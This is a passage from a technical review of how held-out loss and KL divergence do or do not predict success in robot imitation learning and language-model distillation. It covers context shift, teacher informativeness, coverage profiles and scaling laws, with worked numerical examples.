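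Removing the idle periods from the training data raised Diffusion Policy's successes from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70 across four matched comparisons, while its scores on stored demonstrations became slightly worse. The two sets of scores use different frames, so the small decline means little, but neither set indicated a tenfold improvement in success rate. The room was also dimmer than during recording, and in brighter light the same checkpoints trained on untrimmed data started in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2. A held-out set recorded under the training conditions cannot reveal sensitivity to such a change.

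For SmolVLA, action error correlated only weakly with how often the arm started moving (−0.18), but strongly with success among the rollouts in which it did (−0.81). After 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA started in 21 of 40 rollouts and succeeded in 71% of those, close to π0.5's 73%. The −0.81 correlation was calculated across all five amounts of data, though, so much of it may again reflect the number of demonstrations. It shows that action error tracks performance on the part of the task that the demonstrations contain, but not that action error can be used to pick the better of two policies trained on the same data.

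#### A loss that rises while the policy improves

Cowling also scored 700 checkpoints saved during training. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the training loss on held-out demonstrations rose to between two and five times its initial value, while action error stayed level or fell by as much as 29%. These policies train by removing varying amounts of noise added to demonstrated actions. As they memorise the training actions, they become worse at removing noise from unfamiliar ones at many noise levels, even though the action they finally produce gets closer to the demonstrator's. Stopping each run at its lowest held-out loss would have ended it a tenth of the way through.

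Loss on the training demonstrations was misleading in another way. Policies trained on 12 demonstrations fitted them almost perfectly but performed worst on the robot, so for ACT, higher training loss correlated with more success (+0.86).

Cowling recommends action error for deciding when to stop training and for detecting broken runs, but not for choosing between seeds, converged checkpoints or types of policy. The results come from one task on one arm in one laboratory, so the exact correlations may not carry over to other robots. The main failure has a more general cause, which is that recordings of successful work contain few of the situations in which a policy gets stuck.

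### Language models on their own text

Language models differ from robots in that a teacher can score any context, including those the student reaches by mistake. This makes it possible to test directly how much the source of the contexts matters. (Replayed user conversations raise a related problem, since another model wrote their earlier turns.)

Piskorz and colleagues independently varied the source of the text and the direction of the KL divergence. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students for 150 steps, with three seeds per setting. Accuracy on medical questions at the lower of two learning rates was as follows.

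| Training loss | Student-written text | Teacher-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 67.0% | 68.2% |
| Reverse KL | 69.3% | 5.7% |

The source of the text hardly mattered with forward KL, but training on the teacher's text with reverse KL failed almost completely. That result, however, varied widely between seeds and rose to 27.0% when the teacher's text was sampled at a higher temperature.

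The gradients explain the difference. Under forward KL, the gradient for each token's logit always lies between −1 and 1, so a small change in the mix of contexts can change the update only slightly. The reverse-KL gradient contains the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, which has no upper limit. It also raises the probability only weakly for tokens to which the student assigns low probability, and such tokens are common in teacher-written text.

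Piskorz and colleagues then blended the two models' predictions to produce text anywhere between the teacher's style and the student's, and beyond both. On the Countdown arithmetic puzzle, forward-KL students stayed above 80% accuracy across the range, and their accuracy varied by 5.2 points at the lower learning rate. Reverse-KL students did much better on text closer to their own.

On a harder version of the puzzle, with four numbers instead of three, students trained on text closer to their own scored 10% to 15% higher with either KL direction. The original version had not revealed this difference. The advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning. Most of these experiments used short answers, with teacher responses averaging 94 to 135 tokens, so errors had few tokens over which to compound. With mathematics solutions averaging 622 tokens, student-written text combined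 with reverse KL gave the best result, but each setting was run only once.

#### Entropy on frozen and self-written text

Zucchet and Linderman distilled three Qwen3 teachers into a 0.6-billion-parameter student, using each combination of text source and KL direction. For mathematics problems, they tracked each student's entropy on both stored teacher solutions and the student's own current solutions.

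Both measurements showed that forward KL raises entropy and reverse KL lowers it, but they differed on which setting had the most extreme effect. On stored teacher text, reverse KL lowered entropy most after training on teacher-written text. On the students' own text, forward KL raised entropy most after training on student-written text. The source of the training text also affected entropy on the students' own solutions, but this effect was two to three times smaller than that of KL direction. A frozen bank was therefore enough to find the direction of the main effect, but not its size when the students write their own text. Each of the twelve runs used only one seed, so the finer ordering of the settings is uncertain.

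Higher entropy also makes sampling more likely to pick a wrong token somewhere in a long solution. In tests during training, at temperature 1, forward KL appeared to reduce accuracy, but in the final tests, at 0.6, all twelve students scored between 43.0% and 46.3%, above the untrained student's 42.9%. The sampling temperature therefore affects how often a model reaches difficult contexts, and a bank generated at a different temperature from the one in use may not be representative of the contexts the model reaches.

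#### A low divergence on near-random text

A low loss can be misleading even when it is measured on contexts the student wrote itself. Piskorz and colleagues found a case where the forward KL on a student's fresh responses was low because the responses were close to random. Forward KL is the cross-entropy minus the teacher's entropy, so it can be small when both are large. If teacher and student each spread their probability evenly over 100,000 tokens, the cross-entropy and the entropy are both about 11.5 nats and the divergence is zero.

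This nearly happened when students were trained on their own answers to science and medical questions. Between steps 10 and 20, the divergence became small while cross-entropy and teacher entropy both approached 12 nats, about as high as the vocabulary allows. The students were writing mostly incoherent text, and the teacher's predictions on that text were almost as spread out as theirs, so training would have looked successful to a developer who tracked only the divergence.

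The students did recover, starting with the first tokens of each response. This gave the teacher something coherent to respond to, and the coherent part grew longer as training continued. By step 50, accuracy at a sampling temperature of 0.5 averaged 37% on science questions and 56% on medical ones. In a small test on 20 science prompts, one student's accuracy held steady up to a temperature of 0.7 but dropped sharply at 1.0, where both models' entropy exceeded 7 nats, the entropy of an even choice among about 1,100 tokens.

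A frozen bank of coherent text would avoid this cancellation, but it would not show that the student had started to write nonsense. A developer needs both kinds of context, with the teacher's entropy reported next to the divergence.

### Checking for a change of contexts

As a first check, the evaluator builds a new bank from the trained model's responses. The later checkpoint answers the same held-out prompts at the temperature intended for use, and the evaluator scores both checkpoints on those responses. Together with the scores on the original bank, this gives four averages. The figures below are invented.

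| Average divergence from the teacher, in nats | Text by earlier checkpoint | Text by later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Later checkpoint | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The later checkpoint improved by 0.10 nats on the original bank, but nearly all of that improvement fails to carry over to the contexts it now produces. There, it is only 0.01 nats closer to the teacher than the earlier checkpoint would be.

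This is visible only with all four cells. The split between learning and changed prefixes used earlier for the Tencent study needs only three. Here it would attribute a decrease of 0.10 nats to the student's learning and an increase of 0.11 nats to harder contexts. Taking the two steps in the opposite order gives a decrease of 0.01 nats from learning and an increase of 0.02 nats from harder contexts. Both splits total a rise of 0.01 nats, but when they disagree this much, the size of the gain from learning depends on which contexts the evaluator uses.

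If the values in the lower row were instead 0.30 and 0.50, and the earlier checkpoint scored 0.60 on the new text, the learning would have carried over, but the student would have moved to contexts that are harder for both checkpoints. If both values on the new text were close to zero, the evaluator should check the teacher's entropy and read some of the responses before calling the result a success.

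The comparison should keep the prompts paired and compute its confidence interval by prompt, as with any context bank. It should also report both an average over all tokens and an average over responses. Zucchet and Linderman note that the token average can change when different responses become long, and may even move in the opposite direction to the response average.

The extra work can be small, because a developer who has run a benchmark already has fresh, graded responses from each checkpoint. Scoring them with the teacher shows whether failed responses contain contexts where the gain disappears. To measure recovery directly, a developer can cut responses off after an error, let each checkpoint finish them, and compare how many end correctly.

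A robot has no teacher model that can score every situation. One option is DAgger, in which a person records the action they would have taken in each situation the policy reached. Cowling proposes a test that takes less work and targets the most common failure, where the arm doesn't start moving. The test gives the policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations, when the arm is still at rest, and checks whether the predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet shown that this predicts how often the arm starts.

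If a student gains about as much on fresh contexts as on the original bank, and the responses are coherent, a change of contexts is unlikely to explain a flat benchmark score. The cause is more likely to be what the teacher's predictions reward or how the loss is averaged.

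## When moving closer to the teacher does not make answers right

As the ice-cube example showed, a same-context loss rewards agreement with the teacher, not correct answers. This matters most once a response contains a mistake, because the teacher's own prediction may then lead to a wrong answer. More generally, closer imitation of a teacher does not always improve generalization, a 2021 result by Stanton and colleagues that *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) cites.

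### What a teacher predicts after a mistake

Suppose a student has made an algebra error, and the next token can either continue the calculation or begin a correction with a word such as "Wait". The student gives these options probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the teacher gives them 0.70 and 0.30. The teacher is far more likely to start a correction, but a student with zero divergence from it would still continue the calculation 70% of the time.

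Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation*, call this "prefix failure", meaning that the response has taken a wrong path and almost no continuation reaches the right answer without going back. The teacher then splits its probability between continuing and correcting, and the KL direction affects which option dominates training. In the example, forward KL pushes the student towards "Wait" with a strength of 0.29, while reverse KL pushes with a strength of only 0.04 because the student assigns the word such a low probability.

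Jiang and colleagues also describe a problem that affects both directions. The student did not write "Wait", so the teacher's next prediction is based on a context with one more token of the wrong calculation. That prediction may favor "Wait" again, but the student never gets a target for what should follow it. On-policy training can therefore teach a student to begin a correction but not to complete it. This can still help a student that can finish the correction by itself. In Jiang and colleagues' method, the teacher rewrites the whole response before the student trains on it.

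### Training on problems the student usually fails

Yang and colleagues tested what happens when most of the student's training text is wrong. Their student, Qwen3-1.7B, always solved 684 of a sample of 800 competition problems, leaving 116 on which it could improve. Its average accuracy on those 116 was about 28%, so most of its attempts at such problems are wrong. They then searched 8,000 problems for those the student solved in at most three quarters of its attempts, found 1,034, and used 904 of them for training.

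The study changed the student in five ways. One updated all its parameters. Three froze the model and trained a small addition: a soft prefix (trainable vectors placed before the prompt), one vector added to every prompt token, or a separate vector for each token. The fifth trained a model to rewrite the prompt. The teacher was usually Qwen3-4B. The table compares trained students with the untrained one on the 30 questions of AIME24.

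| Method | Questions gained | Questions lost | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prefix, self-distillation loss | 2 | 6 | −13.3 |
| Soft prefix, 4B teacher | 0 | 2 | −6.7 |
| All parameters, forward KL | 2 | 5 | −10.0 |
| All parameters, reverse KL | 2 | 5 | −10.0 |
| The same with a standard software library, seed 42 | 3 | 5 | −6.7 |
| Seed 0 | 0 | 6 | −20.0 |
| Seed 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.0 |

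The three seeds count as one configuration, with an average change of −8.9 points. Three more configurations, run in separate software, also lost accuracy. That makes eight declines out of eight. If each result were equally likely to go up or down, all eight would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.0078. The training KL kept falling while accuracy declined.

The p-value overstates the evidence. The eight configurations share a training set and a family of models, and most share the same 30 test questions, so they are far from independent tests. Two of them did not use a teacher's predictions on student-written text. One learned from a reward for correct answers, without a teacher, and the other imitated written reference solutions and lost 11.7 points. Without these two, six declines out of six give p ≈ 0.03. Both of the excluded configurations also declined, so something other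 than the teacher's guidance, such as the narrow training set, may have contributed to the declines.

The falling KL is also weaker evidence than an improvement on fixed contexts would be, because it is measured during training on the student's newest responses and so reflects both learning and a change of contexts. The study shows that a falling training KL can accompany lower accuracy, but it does not show how KL would have changed on a frozen bank of contexts.

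#### Is the wrong prefix to blame?

Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the teacher reads a prefix that already contains the error, so its predictions reinforce the error instead of correcting it. To check that their software worked, they distilled Qwen2.5-1.5B into Qwen2.5-0.5B. The student's accuracy on 1,319 GSM8K questions rose from 43.6% to 48.2%, a gain of 4.6 points (95% interval 2.0 to 7.4), so a general fault in the training code is unlikely. But this control changed the student, problem difficulty, learning rate and number of training steps all at once, so it can't show which mattered. A cleaner control would train the same Qwen3-1.7B on problems it usually solves.

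In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt each mathematics problem 128 times, grouped the problems by success rate, and trained on 100 problems from each group. The teacher was the same model as the student, but with a hint drawn from a reference solution. On problems that the student initially solved in more than 60% of attempts, training on the student's own text kept much of the benefit of the hint and worked better than training on the teacher's text. On problems that the student had never solved, training on its own text helped only marginally, while training on the teacher's text helped substantially. The same pattern appeared on 100 held-out problems that the student had never solved.

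This supports part of Yang and colleagues' explanation, because the model and the source of the problems stayed the same while the success rate varied. It suggests that students learn little from a teacher's comments on failed attempts. It does not show that the comments do harm, since Hao and colleagues' students improved slightly on the hardest problems.

Yang and colleagues also scored alternative rewrites of a prompt by the likelihood the teacher gave them. These scores had a rank correlation of −0.41 with correct answers, so picking the highest-scoring rewrites would have selected worse ones. This is direct evidence that closer agreement with a teacher can accompany fewer correct answers, although it concerns prompts and not the student's reasoning. Another of their results suggests a different cause for some of the losses. The trained soft prefixes for 94 problems were almost identical,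 with cosine similarities of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. This method had apparently learned one general shift in behavior for all problems, so its losses need not come from particular errors that the teacher reinforced.

#### Three grading artefacts

Yang and colleagues also found three ways in which their benchmark could have given a false result. The first was the lenient grader mentioned earlier, which took the last number in a short response as the answer. With this grader, one checkpoint appeared to raise accuracy from 14.2% to 25.8%. When a boxed answer was required, the same checkpoint raised accuracy only from 18.3% to 19.2%.

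A limit of 2,000 tokens had the opposite effect. It cut off the reasoning before any answer appeared, so the untrained and trained students both scored zero. A developer who saw only these scores would conclude that training had made no difference.

The third artefact was leakage. Some rewritten prompts contained unfinished solutions or even boxed answers, which inflated apparent gains by 10 points in one setting and 20 in another. Excluding such prompts reduced the best possible improvement from rewriting on MATH-500 from 20 points to about two. All three artefacts can mislead someone checking a diagnostic against a benchmark, because they change the score without changing what the student has learned.

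### Stronger teachers and closer teachers

A teacher's predictions may be a poor guide for reasons other than a wrong prefix. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distilled each of four teachers into Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Two were standard Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the other two were the same models after additional reinforcement learning. The strongest teacher, the reinforcement-trained 4B model, produced the weakest student, which stayed near 2% on AIME25. The best student came from the reinforcement-trained 1.7B model.

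To explain this, the study measures whether the teacher's feedback separates right responses from wrong ones. For each response, it averages the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's over all tokens. Writing this average as ā, the measure, which the study calls informativeness, is

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}[\bar a \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar a \mid \text{incorrect}].$$

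If ā is −0.30 on correct responses and −0.20 on incorrect ones, informativeness is −0.10, and the feedback discourages correct responses more than incorrect ones. Informativeness was negative throughout training for the strongest teacher. It stayed near zero for the two standard models, and for the best teacher it started below zero but later rose above it. Four teachers are too few to establish informativeness as a predictor, but unlike a same-context loss, it takes into account which responses were correct.

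The size of the initial disagreement with the teacher is also an unreliable guide to downstream performance. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher five kinds of extra information, from a bare final answer to a full solution. Ranking the five by initial disagreement, measured by KL divergence, gave a different order from ranking them by downstream performance.

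The drop in loss during training can be more useful. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the loss and accuracy for seven teacher–student pairs over 200 training steps. The last column is the share of the initial student–teacher accuracy gap that training closed. The first two rows are programming tasks and the rest are mathematics.

| Student | Teacher | Loss, start to lowest | Drop in loss | Accuracy gain | Gap closed |
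|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Same model after reinforcement learning | 0.120 to 0.001 | 99.5% | 7.7 points | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 0.136 to 0.081 | 40.5% | 0.8 points | 13% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 0.263 to 0.092 | 65.1% | 22.8 points | 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 0.099 to 0.069 | 30.4% | 2.1 points | 14% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Same model after reinforcement learning | 0.455 to 0.017 | 96.3% | 12.0 points | 71% |
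| R1-Distill-1.5B | Skywork-7B | 0.210 to 0.131 | 37.7% | 6.3 points | 20% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 0.136 to 0.089 | 34.3% | 2.8 points | 16% |

In a new calculation from these figures, the rank correlation between the percentage drop in loss and the share of the gap closed is 0.79. Two unrelated rankings of seven items would agree this well about once in 40 times. With larger teachers, the loss stopped falling early and accuracy also stopped improving early, so a developer who took the stalled loss as a warning would have been right.

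The final distance from the teacher predicted accuracy gains much less well. Of the two Qwen3-1.7B students, the one that ended closer to its teacher (0.069 against 0.092) gained less than a tenth as much accuracy as the other. Its teacher started only about 14 points more accurate than the student, while the other teacher started about 48 points ahead. These losses were also measured on changing responses, so the correlation doesn't directly validate measuring loss on a frozen bank.

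### Skills transfer more easily than facts

What the teacher knows also matters. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated skills from knowledge in an artificial task. Each fact was a table that mapped pairs of digits to random digits, so a model could not work out an entry it had never learned. A skill was the ability to combine known tables in a new order, solving separate branches of a calculation before joining them. One teacher had learned five extra tables, and another had learned the branching calculations.

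Across four student models, reverse-KL distillation raised average accuracy on unseen branching patterns to 79.1%, compared with 0.7% for a control whose teacher had nothing new to teach. The students reached only 13.1% accuracy on the new facts, and 0.5% when a problem required seven such facts in a row.

The training loss reflected the difference. With the skill teacher, reverse KL fell towards zero and more than 95% of the students' practice answers became correct, whereas with the fact teacher, reverse KL levelled off above zero. The remaining disagreement was concentrated at the digits that depended on a new fact, so averaging over the whole response could easily dilute it.

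Changing the loss to forward KL raised factual accuracy from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma-2-2B. The source of the text made little difference. Tang and Yang attribute the improvement to reverse KL's weak push towards tokens to which the student assigns very low probability. This explanation may be incomplete, because they also describe students that spread their probability over digits they couldn't distinguish. If a student gives all ten digits equal probability and the teacher gives one of them 99.9%, the initial push towards that digit is almost the same under both losses, at 0.82 for reverse KL and 0.90 for forward KL.

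A test with real text gave a similar result. After distillation from a teacher that could answer 85% of a set of questions about events in 2026, the student's accuracy on them went from 11.3% to 9.6%, even though it had trained on those same questions. In mathematics, its accuracy rose from 17.4% to 23.9%, or 13 more correct answers out of 201. Still, it is too strong to say that distillation never teaches new knowledge. Hao and colleagues' students began to learn invented facts from their own responses during 200 passes over a small set, starting with four-token answers and progressing to longer ones, whereas Tang and Yang used three passes over 20,000 prompts.

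### Disagreement that no longer helps

The usefulness of a teacher's predictions can also change within a response. In *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) distilled a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into Qwen3-1.7B and divided each response into 20 parts. The average disagreement between teacher and student stayed clearly above zero until the end, but it varied less and less from token to token. Late in a response, the teacher penalized nearly every token by a similar amount, which gives the student little information about which choices were better.

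Their method stops the distillation loss when the teacher's preferences among the student's four most likely tokens become markedly weaker. The median stopping point was 13% of the way through a response. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 40.1%, compared with 36.8% for training on the whole response. Stopping every response after 4,096 tokens gave 39.4%, so most of the improvement didn't require a separate stopping point for each response. Shuffling the stopping points between responses gave 38.0%. The differences between these variants are small enough that repeated training runs could change their order, but every variant that stopped early did better than training on the whole response. A bank that covers whole responses may therefore contain many positions where a gain has little practical value.

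A model can also come to resemble its teacher in one respect but not another. In *Paritok-4B*, Shi and Chen (2026) trained a model to shorten the files and tool outputs that a coding agent sends to a larger model. The teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, decided which passages to keep and which to drop entirely. Shi and Chen compared the model's last five checkpoints on 100 passages from unfamiliar repositories.

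| Training step | Text overlap with the teacher (chrF) | Output length as a share of input | Share of the teacher's dropped passages also dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 30.1 | 23.3% | 29% |
| 2,000 (released) | 34.2 | 23.6% | 24% |
| 2,200 | 33.2 | 22.1% | 32% |
| 2,400 | 34.4 | 23.1% | 24% |
| 2,538 (final) | 34.8 | 25.0% | 20% |

The final checkpoint's wording was closest to the teacher's by chrF, a measure of text overlap, but it compressed the passages least. The teacher reduced them to 16.2% of their length, so the final checkpoint was closer to the teacher only in text overlap. The differences are small for 100 passages, and chrF is not a same-context loss because it compares finished texts. Shi and Chen released the checkpoint from step 2,000, the only one that passed all four of their tests on real workloads.

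### A benchmark gain can have another cause

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a lower loss and a higher score that the student learned what the teacher was supposed to teach. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that has read a reference solution, so a gain seems to show that the student learned something from those solutions. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, tested this by giving the teacher the solution to a different problem, with a note that it was not a hint. The figures are averages over three mathematics competitions. The rows are not comparable with one another because the 1.7B experiment used a different setup.

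| Student | Untrained | Teacher read the right solution | Teacher read another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.9% | 40.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.7% | 23.1% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 31.1% | 41.4% |

The irrelevant solution worked at least as well on average for every student. The content of the extra text still mattered, because physics examples reduced accuracy and made many responses repeat themselves without ending. When the 4B teacher received only the problem, the student's AIME24 score fell from 23.2% to 1.2%.

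Hao and colleagues found gains even when the teacher read wrong solutions. Giving the teacher a one-line instruction to reason briefly raised average accuracy by 17.5 points, and an instruction to commit to a single approach raised it by 16.9. Giving it the correct reference solution added 10.6 points, and an instruction to question every step added 1.7. The two most effective instructions also lowered the teacher's entropy most, so the students may have learned a more decisive style of reasoning. To claim that a student learned from particular information, a developer needs a control in which the teacher reads irrelevant information of the same kind.

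### Checking whether the teacher is worth following

An evaluator can check whether a gain occurs where it can help by splitting the context bank by whether the prefix is still correct. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a simple version of this check in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They sorted student responses by whether their final answer was correct, cut them off at different lengths and let the teacher finish them. As the prefix grew longer, the teacher's accuracy stayed level or rose on correct responses but fell markedly on incorrect ones, even though the teacher had the reference solution in its prompt.

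The correctness of the final answer is only a rough label for a prefix, because an incorrect response may begin with many correct steps. A person or a separate model should therefore mark the first error. If the evaluator locates the error by finding where the teacher's completions start to fail, the teacher will do badly after that point by construction. Correct responses also tend to come from easier problems. Using only prompts for which the student wrote both a correct and an incorrect response removes much of this difference in difficulty.

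The evaluator then calculates the gain separately for each of the two parts of the bank and has the teacher and both checkpoints finish responses from the same prefixes. The figures below are invented.

| | Prefix still correct | Prefix contains an error |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence, earlier checkpoint | 0.30 nats | 0.60 nats |
| Divergence, later checkpoint | 0.22 nats | 0.40 nats |
| Correct completions, earlier checkpoint | 70% | 30% |
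| Correct completions, later checkpoint | 71% | 24% |
| Correct completions, teacher | 88% | 32% |

Most of the gain here comes from prefixes that contain an error. The teacher rarely reaches the right answer from these prefixes, and the student now reaches it less often than before. This result would support Yang and colleagues' explanation. The developer could respond by computing the loss only up to the first error or by having the teacher rewrite the response from that point.

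If the teacher instead finished 80% of the faulty prefixes correctly, the problem would be in how training transfers the teacher's ability to recover to the student. Forward KL or training on the teacher's own continuations would then be worth trying. With 100 prompts, each completion rate can have a standard error of up to 5 points, so confirming a drop from 30% to 24% may take several hundred prompts.

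## When an average loss hides what decides success

A same-context loss is a mean, so it can fall while the predictions that decide success get worse. Suppose a 1,000-token solution works only if five of its tokens are right, and the model gives the right choice a probability of 0.9 at each. Further training lowers the loss by 0.02 nats at each of the other 995 tokens and raises it by 1 nat at each of these five. The mean loss falls by 0.015 nats per token, but the chance of getting all five tokens right drops from 59% to 0.4%. An average over responses has the same weakness, because small improvements on most responses can outweigh complete failure on a few.

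### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that counts such losses. It compares the probability that a model gives to a complete response with the probability that a reference source gives it. The reference can be a teacher model or whatever process produced the training data. With π_D for the reference, π̂ for the model, x for a prompt and y for a response that the reference wrote, the coverage profile is

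$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

This is the share of reference responses whose probability under the model is at least N times too low. Despite the name, a lower value is better, because the measure counts the responses the model misses.

N corresponds to the number of attempts in best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and a grader keeps the best one. If the model gives a response 1/N of its reference probability, N attempts by the model are roughly as likely to produce it as one attempt by the reference. If the model gives it far less, N attempts will rarely produce it. Chen and colleagues prove that a low Cov_N is sufficient, and in general necessary, for best-of-N to come close to the reference's success rate. A model can do better on a particular task than its profile suggests, because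 it may reach the right answer in a way the reference would not.

The profile and the KL divergence summarise the same numbers. Each reference response has a log ratio, ln(π_D/π̂). The KL divergence over complete responses is the mean of these log ratios, and Cov_N is the share of them that reach ln N. A low mean limits how large that share can be. For N greater than e,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi) \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi)}{\ln(N/e)}.$$

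Negative log ratios could cancel large positive ones in the mean, so the proof uses the expression ln r − 1 + 1/r, which is never negative, where r = π_D/π̂. The average of 1/r over reference responses is at most 1, because it sums the model's own probabilities, so the average of the whole expression is at most the KL divergence. For a missed response, the expression is at least ln N − 1 + 1/N. Multiplying that minimum by the share of missed responses gives a lower limit on the KL divergence, and dropping the small term 1/N gives the bound.

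The divergence in this formula is the total over all tokens in the response. Even a small forward KL of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. With N = 100, the bound then allows a missed share of up to 2.8, which rules nothing out because a share cannot exceed 1.

### Two models with different errors

Suppose the reference always writes a good response. Model A makes every good response e ≈ 2.7 times less likely than the reference does. Model B matches the reference exactly on 95% of prompts, but on the other 5% it makes every good response e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times less likely.

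| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence per response | 1 nat | 0.5 nats |
| Most that the bound allows to be missed at N = 10 | 77% | 38% |
| Actually missed at N = 10 | 0% | 5% |
| Success with one attempt | 37% | 95% |
| Success with ten attempts | 99% | 95% |

Model B has half the mean divergence of Model A and is much better with one attempt. Model A overtakes it at seven attempts, and further attempts barely help Model B. Model B is therefore better for a user who reads a single answer, but Model A is better for a programmer who can run ten programs against tests. Model A may also be better for further reinforcement learning, which needs some correct attempts to reward.

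The bound is also very loose for Model A. Model A misses nothing from N = 3 onwards, but the bound guarantees a missed share of at most 5% only when N is at least e²¹, or about 1.3 billion.

A mean can exaggerate a problem as well as hide one. Suppose the reference writes a certain response once in 1,000 times. A training set of 500 examples has a 61% chance of not containing it. If it doesn't, a model that copies the training frequencies gives the response zero probability, so its KL divergence is infinite, although it misses only 0.1% of responses. Chen and colleagues prove that, for this kind of reason, next-token training can improve coverage faster than it lowers the divergence. They also trained models on graph puzzles of three lengths, a small share of which were too hard to learn. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to puzzle length, but the missed share did not.

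### A falling loss with worsening coverage

In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, a small transformer had to find a path through a graph. Each graph had four valid paths, and a rule about odd and even node numbers determined which one was the reference path. The rule was reversed in 10% of graphs. Working out whether it was reversed required a calculation using half of the nodes, which was too hard for the model to learn during fine-tuning.

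The KL divergence fell throughout the 50,000 training steps. The missed share fell at first but rose again in the second half of training, as the model gave up the rarer rule to fit the common one better.

A simplified calculation shows why. A model that can't tell which of two rules applies has to divide its probability between their paths. If it divides it equally, the divergence is 0.69 nats, each path gets at least half the probability it should when its rule applies, and the model succeeds 50% of the time with one attempt and 97% with five. If it puts 90% on the common rule's path, the divergence falls to 0.33 nats and success with one attempt rises to 82%. But the rarer rule's path then gets only a tenth of the probability it should when that rule applies, and success with five attempts falls to 94%.

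Across the saved checkpoints, KL divergence and the coverage profile predicted pass@N about equally well when N was small, but the coverage profile predicted it better when N was large. Chen and colleagues designed the task to separate the two measures, so the results show that coverage can worsen as loss falls, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Predicting accuracy across training budgets

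How well loss predicts downstream performance depends mostly on how the compared models differ. The prediction is most accurate when the models share a training recipe and differ in the amount of training compute.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. They predict accuracy Q directly from the training computation C:

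$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing scores zero. If ten times more computation halves −ln Q, for example, a model with 50% accuracy should reach 71%.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. They also predicted loss from computation and then accuracy from loss. In that comparison, the average error was 4.4 to 4.7 points, against 1.5 for the direct formula. They attribute the larger error to mistakes in the first step that the second step magnifies. Most loss-like measures still explained more than 95% of the variation in accuracy in these models. The results therefore support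 loss as an indicator of accuracy across training budgets, although the direct formula forecast accuracy better.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) draws a less favourable conclusion from an earlier group's results on 46 tasks. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

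The two studies are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues chose twelve popular benchmarks, kept the mix of training data fixed and fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. When they trained on general web text alone, the formula still fitted eight benchmarks, but accuracy in programming and mathematics stayed near chance. Lourie and colleagues covered many more tasks and several sets of training data, including tasks on which small models score near chance.

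Lourie and colleagues also found that the text used to measure loss can change which training data looks better. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of conversational question answering. The RedPajama models did better at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models did better at a given loss on computer code. Both comparisons used the same test scores and differed only in the text used to measure loss. A narrow range of losses can also hide a real relationship between loss and performance. One group's results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend, but a trend appeared in results from models with a wider range of losses.

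### Models with equal loss or equal size

Researchers knew before the recent work on distillation that equal loss does not guarantee equal performance. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained models to fill in missing words in artificial text whose true probabilities they could calculate. A model with ordinary training reached a loss of 3.204 and 89.9% accuracy on a later task. A second model, trained to do badly on later tasks, reached almost the same loss, 3.206, but only 83.1% accuracy. In models trained on real books, leaving out two standard safeguards against overfitting did not change the loss but lowered accuracy by 1.4 and 1.3 points on two language tasks.

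These tests trained a new classifier on top of each model, so they depended on the model's internal representations as well as its predictions. A model's written answers depend only on its predictions, so the result matters most to a developer who plans further training.

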